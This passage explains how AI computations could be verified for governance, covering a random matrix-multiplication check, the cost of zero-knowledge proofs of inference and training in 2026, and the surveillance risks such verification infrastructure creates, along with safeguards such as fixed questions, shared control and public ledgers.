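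It may seem strange that anyone could check a huge calculation without repeating it. A simple test for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, shows how. Suppose the company claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (2 0; 1 3), A × B = C = (4 6; 10 12)

where semicolons separate the rows. The verifier picks random numbers, say 1 and 5, and multiplies B by them to get 2 and 16. Multiplying A by that result gives 34 and 70. Multiplying C directly by 1 and 5 also gives 34 and 70, so the claim passes. If the company had put a 5 in place of the 4 in C, the last step would have given 35. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this test takes over 3,000 times fewer multiplications than doing the product again. With random numbers drawn from a range of two billion, a false product passes at most once in two billion tries.

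The test still shows the verifier all three matrices. A proof system hides them in roughly four steps.

1. The company commits to the weights and to every intermediate result of the computation.
2. It turns the computation into equations that these hidden numbers must satisfy.
3. Random challenges combine the equations into a few sums, which almost certainly come out wrong if any equation is false. The challenges usually come from hashing the proof so far, so the company can't choose them.
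4. The company reveals a few combined values to show that the sums match its commitments. It adds random masks so that these values give away nothing about the weights.

The verifier needs to know that the committed weights are the ones that matter, but doesn't have to trust the chip or its maker.

Metadata leaks here as well. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system in which a proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 141 megabytes and one for 16,384 tokens takes up 362, so the file size roughly indicates the conversation's length.

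### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. In *ZKTorch* (2025), proving one run of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, took 1,398 seconds. Solberg's system proved a complete answer from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. The proof took 50 times as long as producing the answer.

Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model, and one GPU could produce that many in three weeks. The proofs therefore suit open models, or auditors who may see the weights anyway. They also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary GPU rounding is too irregular to prove this way. A company would have to serve that version instead of the one it trained, and the two agree on the most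 likely next token 86.3 per cent of the time.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. On one H100, it takes about nine seconds per 1,024-token text when it processes 24 texts at once, and a proof is about 18.8 megabytes. By default, the proof covers only the token after the text. *NanoZK* (2026) reports much smaller proofs, about 3.6 kilobytes for each part of a model, but only for small models.

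Training is harder to prove because each step also calculates corrections and updates the weights. Most progress has been in fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, often by training only a small set of added weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that proving a single step takes 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and combines the steps of a whole run into one proof of 4.1 megabytes. For full training, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that proves an update in under a second, but for a network with only 10 million parameters.

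Liang and colleagues have the company prove the finished model's score on a test instead of proving how it was trained. The company commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tune the model to them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they report a proving time of 131 seconds, though they measured the main operations separately instead of timing a complete proof.

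| Statement proved | Largest model | Time to prove | Proof size or time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole answer, weights not hidden | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 megabytes, 19 seconds to check |
| The next token, weights hidden | 401 billion, with 16 billion in use | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 megabytes |
| A score on an auditor's questions | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Under half a second to check |
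| One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion | 249 seconds | Under 4 seconds to check |

Inference proofs are now practical for spot checks. If proving an answer takes 50 times as long as generating it, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 5 per cent to the company's computing costs. Re-running the same answers would add only 0.1 per cent, so a government that can use a sealed evaluation room has little reason to pay for proofs.

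#### The distance to frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the run itself. At that rate, proving the company's 58-day run on 5,000 chips would take about 79,000 years on the same chips. If someone could prove training at the slowdown Solberg reached for inference, the proof would still take eight years on those chips, or five months on all 100,000 chips.

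Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a random sample of training steps. The company would commit to its data, starting weights and model design, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. Network taps would record hashes of the traffic between servers. An auditor would later pick some steps, and the company would repeat them on its GPUs and prove in zero knowledge that the results match both sets of hashes. The proof would cover the GPU's actual arithmetic, including rounding.

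They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mostly because the GPUs must work in a repeatable order. The estimate excludes the cost of the proofs, and nobody has built the system. They list 13 open problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Much of what leading developers do today involves at least one of these.

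Random proofs would miss small changes, just as random re-runs do. If the company falsified 20 of its 200,000 steps, even 1,000 proofs would have less than a 10 per cent chance of catching any of them. The company would also publish hashes at every step, so any reader of the ledger could count and time the steps, unless the company published the hashes in fixed daily batches.

### Surveillance

People who use the company's chatbot have reason to worry, because a system that can check stored conversations for help with biological weapons could also check them for criticism of the president. The same taps and archives would work with different screening software. Keeping old traffic to rescreen with better tests makes cheating risky for the company, but it would also let a newly elected government search what its opponents had typed years earlier.

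O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s with a back door that let officials listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues also say that an agency with access to many companies' records would attract hackers, and that developers who feared leaks might race faster to stay ahead of them.

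They also note that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so the extra harm is uncertain. It could still be considerable, since people tell chatbots things that no street camera would record. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) argues more optimistically that attestation can show a government what code a data centre runs without exposing the data. That is true of the attestation itself, but many of the claims a government wants to check depend on the data.

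#### Which limits would hold

Baker and colleagues would limit verification to work that uses thousands of chips for months. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt gaming cards, but they expect thresholds to need revision as cheaper hardware becomes more capable. Leaving the reporting circuits out of gaming cards would make that exemption technically binding, because no later government could add them to a card already sold. But most people use AI through large data centres, so a size threshold would exempt a student's own computer but not her conversations with a chatbot running on a company's 100,000 chips. The law would determine whether inspectors may look at those conversations.

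The proposal that chips share data only with the owner's knowledge and consent is partly enforceable by technical means. A government can't open a commitment without the salt, and it has nothing to screen without the stored traffic. But it can fine a company that refuses to share them, or treat the refusal as proof of a violation. Consent also comes from the company, not from the customers whose conversations could be exposed.

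Fixing the questions in advance offers stronger protection. An evaluation room or a zero-knowledge proof can release a single yes or no, and any change to the checking program changes its hash. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could accept only updates that several countries have approved. The agreement would have to limit the number of questions as well as their wording, because 33 yes-or-no answers can single out one person among eight billion. A bad question can do harm even with a zero-knowledge proof, because the answer itself may be what an oppressive government wants, such as whether a certain customer asked about Friday's protest.

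Fixed questions also conflict with the secret tests that Shavit and others recommend for catching cheats, since a company can't object to a political search it isn't allowed to see. The order of steps that Liang and colleagues use would resolve this conflict for tests of a model, because the auditor keeps the questions secret until the company has committed to its weights and then has to reveal them. It wouldn't resolve the conflict for searches of customers' conversations, where the search itself causes the harm.

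Shared control places a technical limit on any government acting alone. If three of five states must sign each new screening program, no single state can add a search for its critics. This does not protect people when governments trade favours, and two rivals might readily approve each other's domestic searches. A purely domestic system would have no foreign signatories, so its citizens would depend on courts and legislators for protection. O'Gara and colleagues recommend judicial review, public reporting and a review of the rules at least once a year. These safeguards are promises rather than technical limits, though breaking them openly would damage a government politically.

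A ledger could discourage the government from misusing these records. The government would enter a cryptographic commitment to every question it asked, and would have to reveal the question after a year or two. Journalists and courts could then find out what it had searched for. An official who served a secret order directly on the company would leave no entry in the ledger, so employees would still need legal protection to report such orders.
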